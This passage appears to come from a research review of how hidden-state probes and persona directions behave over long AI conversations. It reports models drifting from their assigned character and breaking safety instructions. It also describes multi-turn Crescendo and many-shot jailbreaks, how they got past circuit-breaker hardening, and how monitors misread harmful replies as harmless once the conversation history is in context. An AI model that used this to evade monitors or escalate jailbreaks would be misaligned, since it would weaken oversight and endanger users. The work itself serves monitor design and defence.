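The assistant axis measures how far a model is from its default character but not what kind of character it has moved toward. A persona vector measures one named trait. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by contrasting a model's hidden states when it was prompted to show the trait with those when it was prompted to suppress it. Chen and colleagues used the vectors to predict and control the personality changes that fine-tuning causes.

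*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) spells out the calculation for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. A judge model rates each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. The method keeps only pairs in which the response to the encouraging prompt scores at least 50 and the response to the discouraging prompt scores below 50. If $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the average hidden states of the two responses in pair $i$, and $S$ is the set of pairs kept, the persona vector is

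$$x = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} (P_i - N_i).$$

Projecting the hidden state at the last token before a reply onto $x$ gives a forecast of that reply. A trajectory feature meant to warn of sycophancy would have to predict it better than this projection does.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) uses persona vectors in an interface meant to help people anticipate how a customised chatbot will behave. Its scores rise linearly with the level of the trait written into the system prompt. This confirms that the vectors respond to instructions, but not that they predict replies, since a model can process an instruction to be cruel and still refuse to follow it. A stronger test would keep the system prompt constant, rate the replies, and check whether the scores separate conversations in which the trait appeared from those in which it didn't. Without such a test, the scores may reflect only the prompt,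 much as Bulut's rebuilt probe identified the problem rather than the attempt.

### ContextEcho: behaviour over a thousand turns

Lu and colleagues' conversations stop at 15 turns, but coding agents can work for hundreds or thousands. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in these longer sessions from behaviour alone, so they could include models whose weights are not public. People donated 57 real Claude Code and Codex CLI sessions, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

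At chosen points in a session, the researchers copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question and discarded the copy, so no question could affect later ones. The five main questions were about the model as a programmer, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0 (a personal answer with no hedging) to 3 (fully assistant-like). As a control, the model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the control score minus the score after the real session.

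They tested 23 models on one Claude Code session of 1,242 turns, or 9,643 agent steps, measuring each model at 12 points except Kimi K2.6, which they measured at only one. The gap reached at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
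| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the developer nor training in reasoning predicts which models drift. The gap can be misleading for models with a low starting score. Opus 4.1, for example, already gives personal answers after filler text, so its score has little room to fall.

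Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model in its usual range, but they recorded hidden states while the model was helping with code. Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after the coding, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. The behaviour Ding and colleagues observed is also much milder than in the case studies. Naming Python as a favourite language is harmless, and the models still identified themselves as AI assistants. Llama, which drifted in philosophical conversations, hardly changed after the coding session, so a model's tendency to drift depends on the kind of conversation.

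The drift mostly appears early and then levels off. In a closer look at the first 1,500 agent steps, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, while Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Over all 57 sessions, tested with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Context compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

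The order of events in the session hardly mattered either. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the answers about as much as the real history did, with differences of less than 0.02. Tracking the trajectory would therefore add little to a monitor for this behaviour.

Most of these measurements gave the model a window of about 30,000 characters instead of the whole session, which could hide drift that builds up slowly. A rerun with full histories found a change of only 0.01 from beginning to end, but the 95 percent interval, −0.17 to 0.18, is wide enough to include a change as large as the average gap of 0.165 in the 57 sessions. That average also depends on the judge. Five judge models gave averages from −0.12 to 0.17, although they agreed on which models drift more.

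Another limitation is that all 23 models read a session that Claude had written, so they may have been picking up Claude's style instead of drifting on their own.

A reminder of about 78 tokens reversed most of the drift. It described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included an example of a terse answer. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, while an unrelated exchange of the same form raised it to only 2.00. Part of the gain came from the reminder nearly giving away the answers to some of the questions. But the effect lasted for about 100 more messages, longer than a memoryless model would predict. A single earlier message can evidently keep its influence for a long time, which fits Beckmann and Butlin's finding that attention retrieves stored states.

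### When projection and behaviour disagree

Ding and colleagues also tested the assistant axis by steering Qwen 3 32B along it. After part of the coding session, they pushed the model's layer 32 hidden states back toward the assistant at four strengths, from zero to 1.5 times the measured shift. The projection recovered, but the behaviour score fell by 0.24 instead of rising. A monitor that tracked only this axis would therefore have shown a recovery even though the behaviour had not improved.

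This small test doesn't show that the axis is irrelevant. It used one layer, whereas capping had useful effects only when applied to several layers at once. The researchers also didn't check whether stronger steering made the answers less fluent. The axis may also reflect deep role-play better than the casual expression of preferences. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between assistant and role-play states, but treats it only as a measurement scale, not as the one true persona direction.

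The hidden-state experiments described here do not cover the newest models. Lu and colleagues' three models either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off, and both Yoo's rebuilt axis and Ding's steering test used Qwen3-32B again. Behavioural tests do cover newer models, which differ from one another even more than the older ones do. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a drift gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. A threshold or drift rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, so anyone who deploys a persona monitor has to recalibrate it for each model.

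## Whether the direction keeps its meaning and whether change is gradual

Using a drift score means assuming that a concept direction measures the same thing at turn 30 as at turn 1. Using it as an early warning also means assuming that behaviour changes gradually, so that the projection moves part of the way before anything goes wrong. Both assumptions fail in some published experiments.

### A factuality direction on opposite day

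Lampinen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the first assumption, following a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B through several conversations. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. This made "yes" and "no" the factual answer equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "yes". Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Others were about the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

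At each turn, the researchers appended each question with both possible answers and scored them with a linear probe. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the score for answer $a$ to question $q$, which is the projection onto the probe's direction apart from a scale factor and a constant. If $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $i$ and $a_i^-$ the non-factual one, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[ \phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-) \right].$$

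A positive margin means factual answers score higher overall, and a negative one means the order has reversed. Because the margin is a sum, comparing question sets of different sizes requires dividing it by the number of questions.

A three-turn script reversed a simple version of the direction. The user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed. In one, the model said the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The separation between factual and non-factual answers weakened after the first turn and reversed over the next two. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

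Gemma's own answers had changed too, from 99.0 percent correct on the general factual questions in an empty context to 11.8 percent after the opposite-day script. The direction might therefore have measured which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To separate the two, the researchers refitted the probe on generic questions from both settings, always labelled by the truth, so that the new direction had to distinguish true answers from false ones even when the model was giving wrong answers on request.

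### Conversations that reverse the direction

The sturdier direction still reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two scripts that Gemma had not written. One was the consciousness conversation mentioned earlier. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and ended by calling itself a god. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's accuracy changed in much the same pattern.

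| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The direction seems to follow what the model's current character would assert about the topic. Lampinen and colleagues favour this role-play interpretation over a change in the model's underlying knowledge. A third script supports it: two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. Measuring speed along this direction would show large steps and constant reversals, even though each character's position was consistent.

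Stories had a much weaker effect when the script presented them as fiction. The margins hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a conscious language model. In both scripts the user asked for a story and the model wrote one, so the model's character never made the claims itself.

A single exchange could undo part of the change. At the end of the chakras script, the researchers added a turn in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved back toward the correct order but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although accuracy on those questions remained at 94.8 percent.

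Steering was unreliable for the same reason. For this test, the researchers fitted a different direction, at the token just before the answer. Steering along it made Gemma more likely to say "yes" in an empty context, but more likely to say "no" after the chakras conversation. It still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

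These results come from a handful of conversations and mostly from one model. Gemma 3 12B changed in a similar but weaker way, and the 4B model hardly changed, so a direction that looks stable in a small model may not be in a larger one. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day reversal. That model answered the consciousness questions at chance level even in an empty context, so there was no baseline for measuring a change.

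### A constant projection with a reversed meaning

Suppose that at turn 1 the factual answer to a question has a projection of 2, the non-factual answer has a projection of −2, and the model gives the factual answer. By turn 30 the two projections have swapped, and the model gives the non-factual answer.

| Turn | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Model's answer | Projection of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
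| 1 | 2 | −2 | Factual | 2 |
| 30 | −2 | 2 | Non-factual | 2 |

The projection of the reply is the same at both turns, so drift and speed along the direction are both zero, even though the model has gone from a true answer to a false one. A snapshot probe that uses the same direction also misses the change. The speed of the whole hidden state would probably be above zero, but it wouldn't show what had changed.

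The opposite error can also occur, where a shift in both projections is mistaken for drift toward falsehood. Let $c$ be the midpoint between the two projections and $g$ half the gap between them, so that a factual reply has a projection of $c + g$ and a non-factual one has $c - g$. If $c$ falls by 3 while $g$ stays at 2, a factual reply falls from 2 to −1, but it still scores 4 points higher than the non-factual one. The consciousness conversation showed a similar pattern, with all answers shifting somewhat toward the non-factual end. One reading per turn isn't enough to distinguish a change in $c$ from a change in $g$ or in the answer itself.

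### Checking the direction at every turn

Anchor questions can measure $c$ and $g$ separately. At each turn, the researcher copies the context, adds a fixed question with each of its two answers, records both hidden states and discards the copy. With ten questions and 20 turns, this takes 400 short additions to contexts the model has already processed. The extra compute is small for research but harder to justify for every conversation in a live service.

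The questions are hard to choose. In the chakras conversation, generic anchor questions would have made the direction appear to work even though it failed on the topic being discussed. Choosing relevant ones requires knowing the topic and the correct answers in advance. Lampinen and colleagues also note that the question itself may change the role the model is playing.

Asking a model about its last reply does not require knowing the topic. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that reads the hidden state at the yes/no answer to "Did you lie in the last message". Its median balanced accuracy, which weights lies and honest replies equally, was 0.82 across models. This fell to 0.79 when the question asked about honesty or truthfulness instead, and the best wording differed between models. Asking the same question at every turn keeps the wording and token position fixed, but the meaning of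 the answer could still change over a conversation.

Another remedy is to fit the direction on examples from many contexts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 percent in accuracy on unfamiliar data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust results across tasks. The paper itself proposes that general and topic-specific truth directions coexist. Variety helps only if it includes the kind of context that causes the failure. The opposite-day examples, for instance, did not protect Gemma's direction in the chakras conversation. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), truth and lie probes often fail when a system prompt gives the model a persona that denies facts. Those tests used single-turn conversations, so they don't show how the probes behave when a persona develops gradually.

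Finding the direction without labels doesn't help either. Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives "yes" and "no" consistent opposite scores, without using labels for which is true. They kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified generic questions with at least 90 percent accuracy in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of the directions from those runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

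When a direction appears to fail, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results for one frozen direction alongside probes refitted in each condition. Suppose a direction from turn 1 has an AUROC of 0.5 at turn 30, while a probe refitted at turn 30 reaches 0.9 on held-out questions. The hidden states still contain the distinction, but along another direction. If the frozen direction instead had an AUROC of 0.1, it would still separate the answers well with its sign reversed. Researchers can distinguish these cases using labels from turn 30, but those labels aren't available when a monitor is in use.

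The assistant axis needs the same check, because Lu and colleagues built it from single replies with no earlier conversation. One could take contexts from turn 15, ask for an assistant-like and an in-character reply to the same question, and see whether the axis still ranks them correctly.

### The assumption of independence over time

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that neglect of change over time is a general problem in interpretability. Their main target is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises the use of many vectors, and it adds up the penalty one token at a time. If $z_t$ is the list of weights at token $t$ and $R(z_t)$ is the penalty, this amounts to assuming

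$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probability is a product of identical terms, so the method treats the concepts at each token as independent of the earlier ones and equally numerous throughout the text.

Hidden states from two pretrained models contradicted both parts of that assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe the states at a given position rose steadily through the text. The correlation between states a fixed distance apart also depended on where in the text they were. Both measures stayed nearly flat in an artificial signal built to have constant statistics. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in a state.

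These measurements cover tokens rather than turns. But if the spread of hidden states grows with context, the normal range of a projection or a speed may differ between turn 1 and turn 30, so a monitor should compare each reading with readings from uneventful conversations of the same length.

Lubana and colleagues propose a tool that splits each state into a part predictable from earlier states and a new part:

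$$h_t = h_t^{\text{predictable}} + h_t^{\text{new}}.$$

An attention layer estimates the predictable part from the context, and a sparse autoencoder handles the remainder, or new part. The researchers trained this system on a billion tokens' worth of hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, then applied it to the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats. The predictable part separated user text from assistant text and followed a smooth path. Its score on a measure of winding, where lower values mean a straighter path, was about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the sparse autoencoders and the new part.

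Some of that smoothness is built in, because the predictable part is a weighted combination of past states. The winding was also measured on a two-dimensional plot, and most of the chats had only one turn within 350 tokens. The split could still be useful for monitoring, since a large new component would mark a turn that was hard to predict from the earlier conversation, but it has not yet been tested as a predictor of behaviour.

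### How steady evidence produces a sudden switch

Even when a direction is reliable, the behaviour may not change in step with the projection. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why. It treats the model as weighing two hypotheses: that it should act as a given persona, and that it shouldn't. Each earlier exchange in which the model acted as the persona is evidence for the first.

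In Bayesian inference, one multiplies the prior odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence accumulates as a sum. The researchers' formula for the probability $p$ of a persona-like answer is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds, which is strongly negative for a persona that training has suppressed. $N$ is the number of earlier exchanges, and $\gamma$ sets how much they count. If $\alpha$ is 0, every exchange adds the same amount, and if it is between 0 and 1, later exchanges add less than earlier ones. Steering with strength $m$ adds $am$ to the log odds, whatever the context.

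Take $b = -8$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no steering. The log odds are then $2\sqrt{N} - 8$.

| Exchanges | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of a persona-like answer | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The first exchange raises the log odds by 2 but the probability by only 0.2 percentage points, while the seventeenth raises the log odds by 0.25 and the probability by 6 points. Most of the internal change happens while the behaviour still looks normal, because probabilities near 0 or 1 respond very little to changes in log odds. Doubling both $b$ and $\gamma$ makes the switch sharper. The crossover stays at 16 exchanges, but the probability rises from 12 to 88 percent in 8 exchanges instead of 16.

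The crossover is the point where the log odds reach zero:

$$N^* = \left( -\frac{am + b}{\gamma} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the example, it is $(8/2)^2 = 16$. With $a = 2$, steering toward the persona at strength 1 moves it earlier, to $(6/2)^2 = 9$, and steering away at the same strength delays it to $(10/2)^2 = 25$.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each exchange paired a question about whether the model would say a given statement with a recorded answer that fitted the persona. They used 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 exchanges and sampled 100 random sequences for each combination of length and steering strength. Predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B followed the same kind of curve but switched after only a few exchanges.

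That correlation doesn't show that anyone could forecast a switch from the first few turns. The researchers fitted the four constants to data from every context length at some steering strengths, then predicted the results at other strengths. A monitor would have to estimate the constants from the early part of one conversation, and small errors in them would change the forecast. In the example, setting $\gamma$ at 1.8 instead of 2 moves the predicted crossover from 16 to about 20.

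The formula also describes averages over 100 sequences in which every exchange pushes the same way, while real users change the subject and sometimes push back. The formula fails under very strong steering, which brings the answers close to 50 percent whatever the context.

Within those limits, the formula shows when a path could add information to a snapshot. Suppose two conversations have log odds of −2 after nine exchanges. One started at −8 with $\gamma = 2$ and will cross zero at exchange 16. The other started at −3.5 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and will cross zero at exchange 49. A snapshot probe that measures only the log odds gives both the same score. The starting value or the latest step would show which is closer to switching. This advantage depends on how much conversations differ in their rate of change, and it would disappear if they all shared the same constants.

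### Do conversations settle?

Accumulating evidence would move a conversation past a threshold. Some researchers instead describe conversations that settle, in which case early movement would be a poor predictor of later trouble. The experiments so far are small and measure different things.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors, regions that a system reaches from different starting points. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against copies of themselves and in 17 pairs of different models. They tracked the conversations using text embeddings of the replies, not hidden states. In debates between copies of the same model, the embeddings began in a shared region and moved toward a region characteristic of that model.

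The paper's main measure of separation is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread $W(A)$ of the first model's own final replies. Scores for eight models ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But if $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two groups, the average squared distance is

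$$d^2(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2.$$

Dividing by $W(A)$ always gives at least 1, even when the two groups share a centre. The better evidence is that runs with three random seeds ended in similar regions, and that the pattern persisted when the researchers removed the debating roles.

The regions are also broad. By the last turn, replies on different topics had moved closer together in three of the eight models, as they would if drawn into a narrow attractor, but further apart in the other five. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each debated itself, so the end point of a chatbot's conversation with a person probably depends on that person.

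In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that drift settles at an equilibrium. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, again without using hidden states. They tested two Llama models and a Qwen model in an eight-turn writing task with increasingly conflicting instructions and in simulated customer-service conversations. The divergence fluctuated without growing steadily. Reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in the customer-service conversations.

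To detect a pull toward equilibrium, they fitted a line to the change in divergence $D$ from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t.$$

A negative slope $b$ means that high values tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B without reminders. But independent noise around a fixed average also gives a slope of −1, because the reading after an unusually high one is usually ordinary. With such noise, the fitted line should explain half the variance in the change, and it explained 49 percent for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B. Even a random walk tends to give a negative slope in a series this short.

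With reminders, the slope for Llama 8B was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that each deviation would overshoot the equilibrium and grow instead of shrinking. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 70B also rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, when it should have fallen. These data are compatible with a stable average but provide little evidence of a force restoring it, and eight turns are too few to rule out slow drift.

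A small exploratory study posted on an online forum reports abrupt change rather than settling. A student ran 26 dialogues with Llama 3.1 70B, 14 with an instruction never to use contractions and 12 testing safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. In 20 of those, the student saw a sharp transition after a period of compliance, most often around turn 10.

The design makes it hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. The author recorded hidden states only every fifth turn, so a change spread over four turns could look like a single jump. The label is also binary, since a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't, so it has to change all at once even if the tendency to use contractions grew slowly.

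The study also reports that states at turn 5 predicted an eventual break with 71.4 percent accuracy. All 12 safety dialogues broke, so only the 14 contraction dialogues could test a prediction, and 71.4 percent of 14 is 10. Nine of the 14 broke, so always predicting a break would have been right nine times. The turn-5 states did better by only one dialogue, using layers chosen from among 80.

### Speed and projection before a switch

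The shape of the change determines which measurement can give a warning. Suppose the projection starts at −8 and reaches 0, where bad behaviour becomes more likely than not, at turn 16. It could get there by rising by the same amount every turn, by following the curve from the worked example, or by staying constant until one message causes a jump.

| Path | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 9 | Turn 15 | Turn 16 | Step into turn 15 | Step into turn 16 |
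|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | −7.5 | −6 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diminishing evidence | −6 | −4 | −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Jump | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Speed gives little warning of the switch in any of these cases. Under diminishing evidence the projection slows down as the switch approaches, so a monitor triggered by acceleration would miss it. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two readings has noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, several times the size of the steps before the switch. The level of the projection is much easier to read, because by turn 9 it has risen by 4.5 on the steady path and by 6 under diminishing evidence.

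Neither speed nor level signals a jump in advance. A reading at the marker that opens the reply could still detect the jump, but a snapshot probe would work as well there as a speed measurement.

An average over many conversations can't show whether the change in each one was gradual or sudden. If the projection jumps at a single turn in each of 100 conversations, and the jumps are spread evenly over turns 6 to 15, the average rises steadily for ten turns. An apparent build-up before an agent cheats could arise in the same way. Aligning the conversations by the turn of the switch and plotting each one separately would show whether the projection had moved beforehand, provided the recording includes every turn.

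## Jailbreaks that unfold over many turns

A filter that checks each message separately can miss a gradual jailbreak. A snapshot probe is more likely to catch it, because the current hidden state also contains some information about earlier messages. But a probe trained only on single requests may misclassify the same harmful content at the end of a long conversation.

### A harmful reply that looks harmless in context

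Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found this failure in Llama 3 8B and in a version hardened with circuit breakers. This extra training disrupts harmful replies by moving their hidden states far from their usual region. Single-request attacks of kinds not used in that training succeeded against the hardened model 3.8 percent of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks, which escalate slowly, succeeded 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent against the original model.

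For each model, the researchers trained a small neural network as a probe on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful pairs of requests and replies. The probe took the hidden state at each token of the reply as input and was 99.7 percent accurate for the original model and 99.9 percent accurate for the hardened one. Accuracy on new replies may be lower, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token, so tokens from the same reply could be in both the training and test sets.

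They then took five successful manual attacks and kept the final harmful reply fixed while changing how much of the conversation came before it. As they included more turns, the probe tended to classify fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn, though one attack didn't follow this pattern. With the full conversation in context, the reply's states were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones.

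Replacing the conversation with a direct request made the probe classify many more of the reply's tokens as harmful. Pasting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference. Hiding the model's own earlier replies from its attention raised the share classified as harmful in some attacks but hardly changed it in others. The effect therefore seems to come from the content of the history rather than its division into turns.

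Every reading in the experiment comes from the same final reply, so the experiment does not follow a trajectory over turns. It shows that adding more history shifts the probe's reading of this reply toward harmless, but it does not show that the state drifts step by step as an attack proceeds. The readings may also reflect some other difference between single requests and long conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Putting an unrelated harmless conversation before the same reply would test this.

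*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports a similar shift for attacks that put many examples of a model complying before the harmful request. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the hidden state at the last token was in the harmful region after one example and entirely on the harmless side after 16. The state moved in a nearly straight line on a plot whose axes came from separate harmful and harmless prompts, so its path was not the arc that PCA produces when fitted to a random walk.

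### Probes trained on conversations

A snapshot probe can do much better when its training data includes conversations. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using three automated attack methods, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, before the model replied, and computed each harmfulness direction by subtracting the average state in harmless dialogues from the average state in attacks. They fitted the directions on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals with matching topics and tested them on 100 other goals.

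The direction computed from final attack turns separated harmful from harmless conversations better in the middle and late stages than at the start. It worked best with the whole history in context, and generally did worse when the model saw only the current message or when the researchers joined the conversation into one user message. The last result differs from that of Bullwinkel and colleagues, but they took hidden states from the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez took them from the user's message.

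The test goals make the separation easier than it would be in practice. The harmful goals include weapons and fraud, and many of the harmless goals are trivia questions, so a direction that detects only the topic would also score well. The direction may also reflect how each attack program writes. Directions from different programs had low to moderate cosine similarity and worked less well on one another's attacks, and X-Teaming's direction was the furthest from the other two.

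Husieva and Alvarez read one hidden state at a time and found that it became more informative as the attack went on. They conclude that defences need to model changes over time, but this result supports a simpler defence that reads single states. The direction they found by comparing successful attacks with failed ones was only weakly aligned with harmfulness, so a probe can recognise that a conversation is harmful without predicting whether the model will comply.

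### From one step to a path

Detecting attacks from changes in hidden states goes back to *Get my drift?* (2024), in which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues compared states at only two points. They wanted to know when a model had started to follow instructions hidden in a document it was meant only to read. They recorded the state at the last token after the user's task and again after the document, then subtracted the first from the second to get what they called an activation delta.

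A linear probe on this difference had an AUROC above 0.99 in six models. Its training data contained no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, but the test data contained both. The added text can make poisoned documents longer than clean ones, so the test also included sets of several paragraphs from another source to check that the probe wasn't just measuring length.

The delta is a single step, and the probe receives the whole vector, including its direction. Subtracting the first state also removes whatever was specific to the user's task, which is one ordinary reason a trajectory feature can outperform a snapshot. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggested that the method could extend to conversations if each turn had the same two-part form. Later detectors follow the state over many turns, but some keep only the length of each step.

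### Five numbers and a hidden state

Kulkarni's *Latent Adversarial Detection* is the most direct attempt to detect gradual jailbreaks from the shape of the hidden-state path. Its central idea, "adversarial restlessness", is that this path should be longer in an attack than in a harmless conversation. An attacker first builds trust, then steers toward the goal, then makes the harmful request, and each change of phase moves the hidden state. The list below gives the paper's five features in the notation used earlier for states, steps and path length.

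| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Speed | $\lVert v_t \rVert$ |
| Cosine between successive states | $\cos(h_t, h_{t-1})$ |
| Path length | $L_t$ |
| Change in speed | $\lVert v_t \rVert - \lVert v_{t-1} \rVert$ |
| Average speed | $L_t / (t-1)$ |

Four of the five features depend only on step lengths. The fifth is a cosine between two states rather than two steps, so none of the features measures whether the path bends.

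At each user turn, the detector combines these numbers with the full hidden state and passes them to an XGBoost classifier made of 300 small decision trees. It flags the conversation as soon as the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5. The table gives the main results, with ranges across models.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, synthetic data (Gemma) | 76.2% | Not reported |
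| Snapshot and path features, synthetic data (Gemma) | 93.8% | 3.5% |
| Snapshot and path features, mixed data | 85–89% | 2–4% |
| Path features alone | 87–93% | 57–74% |
| Threshold on path length alone | 99–100% | 29–62% |
| Trained on synthetic data, tested on real chats | Not reported | 97–99% |

The rise from 76.2 to 93.8 percent is the paper's main evidence that the path adds information beyond the snapshot, but the paper doesn't compare the two detectors at the same false-positive rate. Both used a threshold of 0.5, and adding features can change how often a classifier's scores exceed it.

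Without the snapshot's false-positive rate, we can't tell how much of the gain is real. The synthetic test set has 597 attacks and 200 harmless conversations. Suppose the snapshot flagged one of the harmless conversations (0.5 percent) and its scores followed normal distributions with equal spread. Lowering its threshold until it flagged seven (3.5 percent) would raise its detection rate from 76.2 to about 93 percent, which would account for nearly all of the gain. If it already flagged seven at the original threshold, the whole gain would be real.

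Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Kulkarni reports at least 97 percent detection in each of the six attack categories, which is impossible if the overall rate is 93.8 percent, so the figures must come from different runs. After training on mixed data, the Gemma detector caught 89.2 percent of the synthetic attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent.

The result on mixed data depends heavily on which attacks the test set contains. Of its 963 attacks, 597 are synthetic, 200 come from the scripted SafeDialBench set, and only 166 come from real chats. The best detector, on Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 95.5 percent of the synthetic attacks, all of the SafeDialBench attacks and 55.3 percent of the real ones, or 89.4 percent overall. Across models and experiments, detectors caught 47 to 71 percent of the attacks in real chats, even when the training data included real chats. Detectors on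 all four models missed the same 32 real attacks, about a fifth of the 166.

Even these real attacks are a poor test of gradual escalation, because many of the users may have asked for something forbidden early on. The labels come from an automatic moderation filter that flagged individual messages, and the first flagged message came on average about a quarter of the way through the conversation. The synthetic attacks turned openly harmful about 81 percent of the way through.

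### What the path features contribute on their own

Path features without the hidden state flagged most harmless conversations, so the hidden state keeps false alarms down. This is hard to reconcile with Kulkarni's claim that detection is independent of content. That claim rests on a sparse autoencoder test where removing the 1,000 most important of 65,536 features lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. But those 1,000 are only 1.5 percent of the features, and others may carry the same information. In the same analysis, the autoencoder features accounted for 93.9 percent of the classifier's feature importance and the path features for 6.1 percent.

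A threshold on path length raised fewer false alarms than the trained classifier that used path length as one of its five inputs. A classifier with more information should do at least as well if it is trained and calibrated for the same task. A cutoff of 0.5 may be a poor choice for the path features, or the two results may come from different test data.

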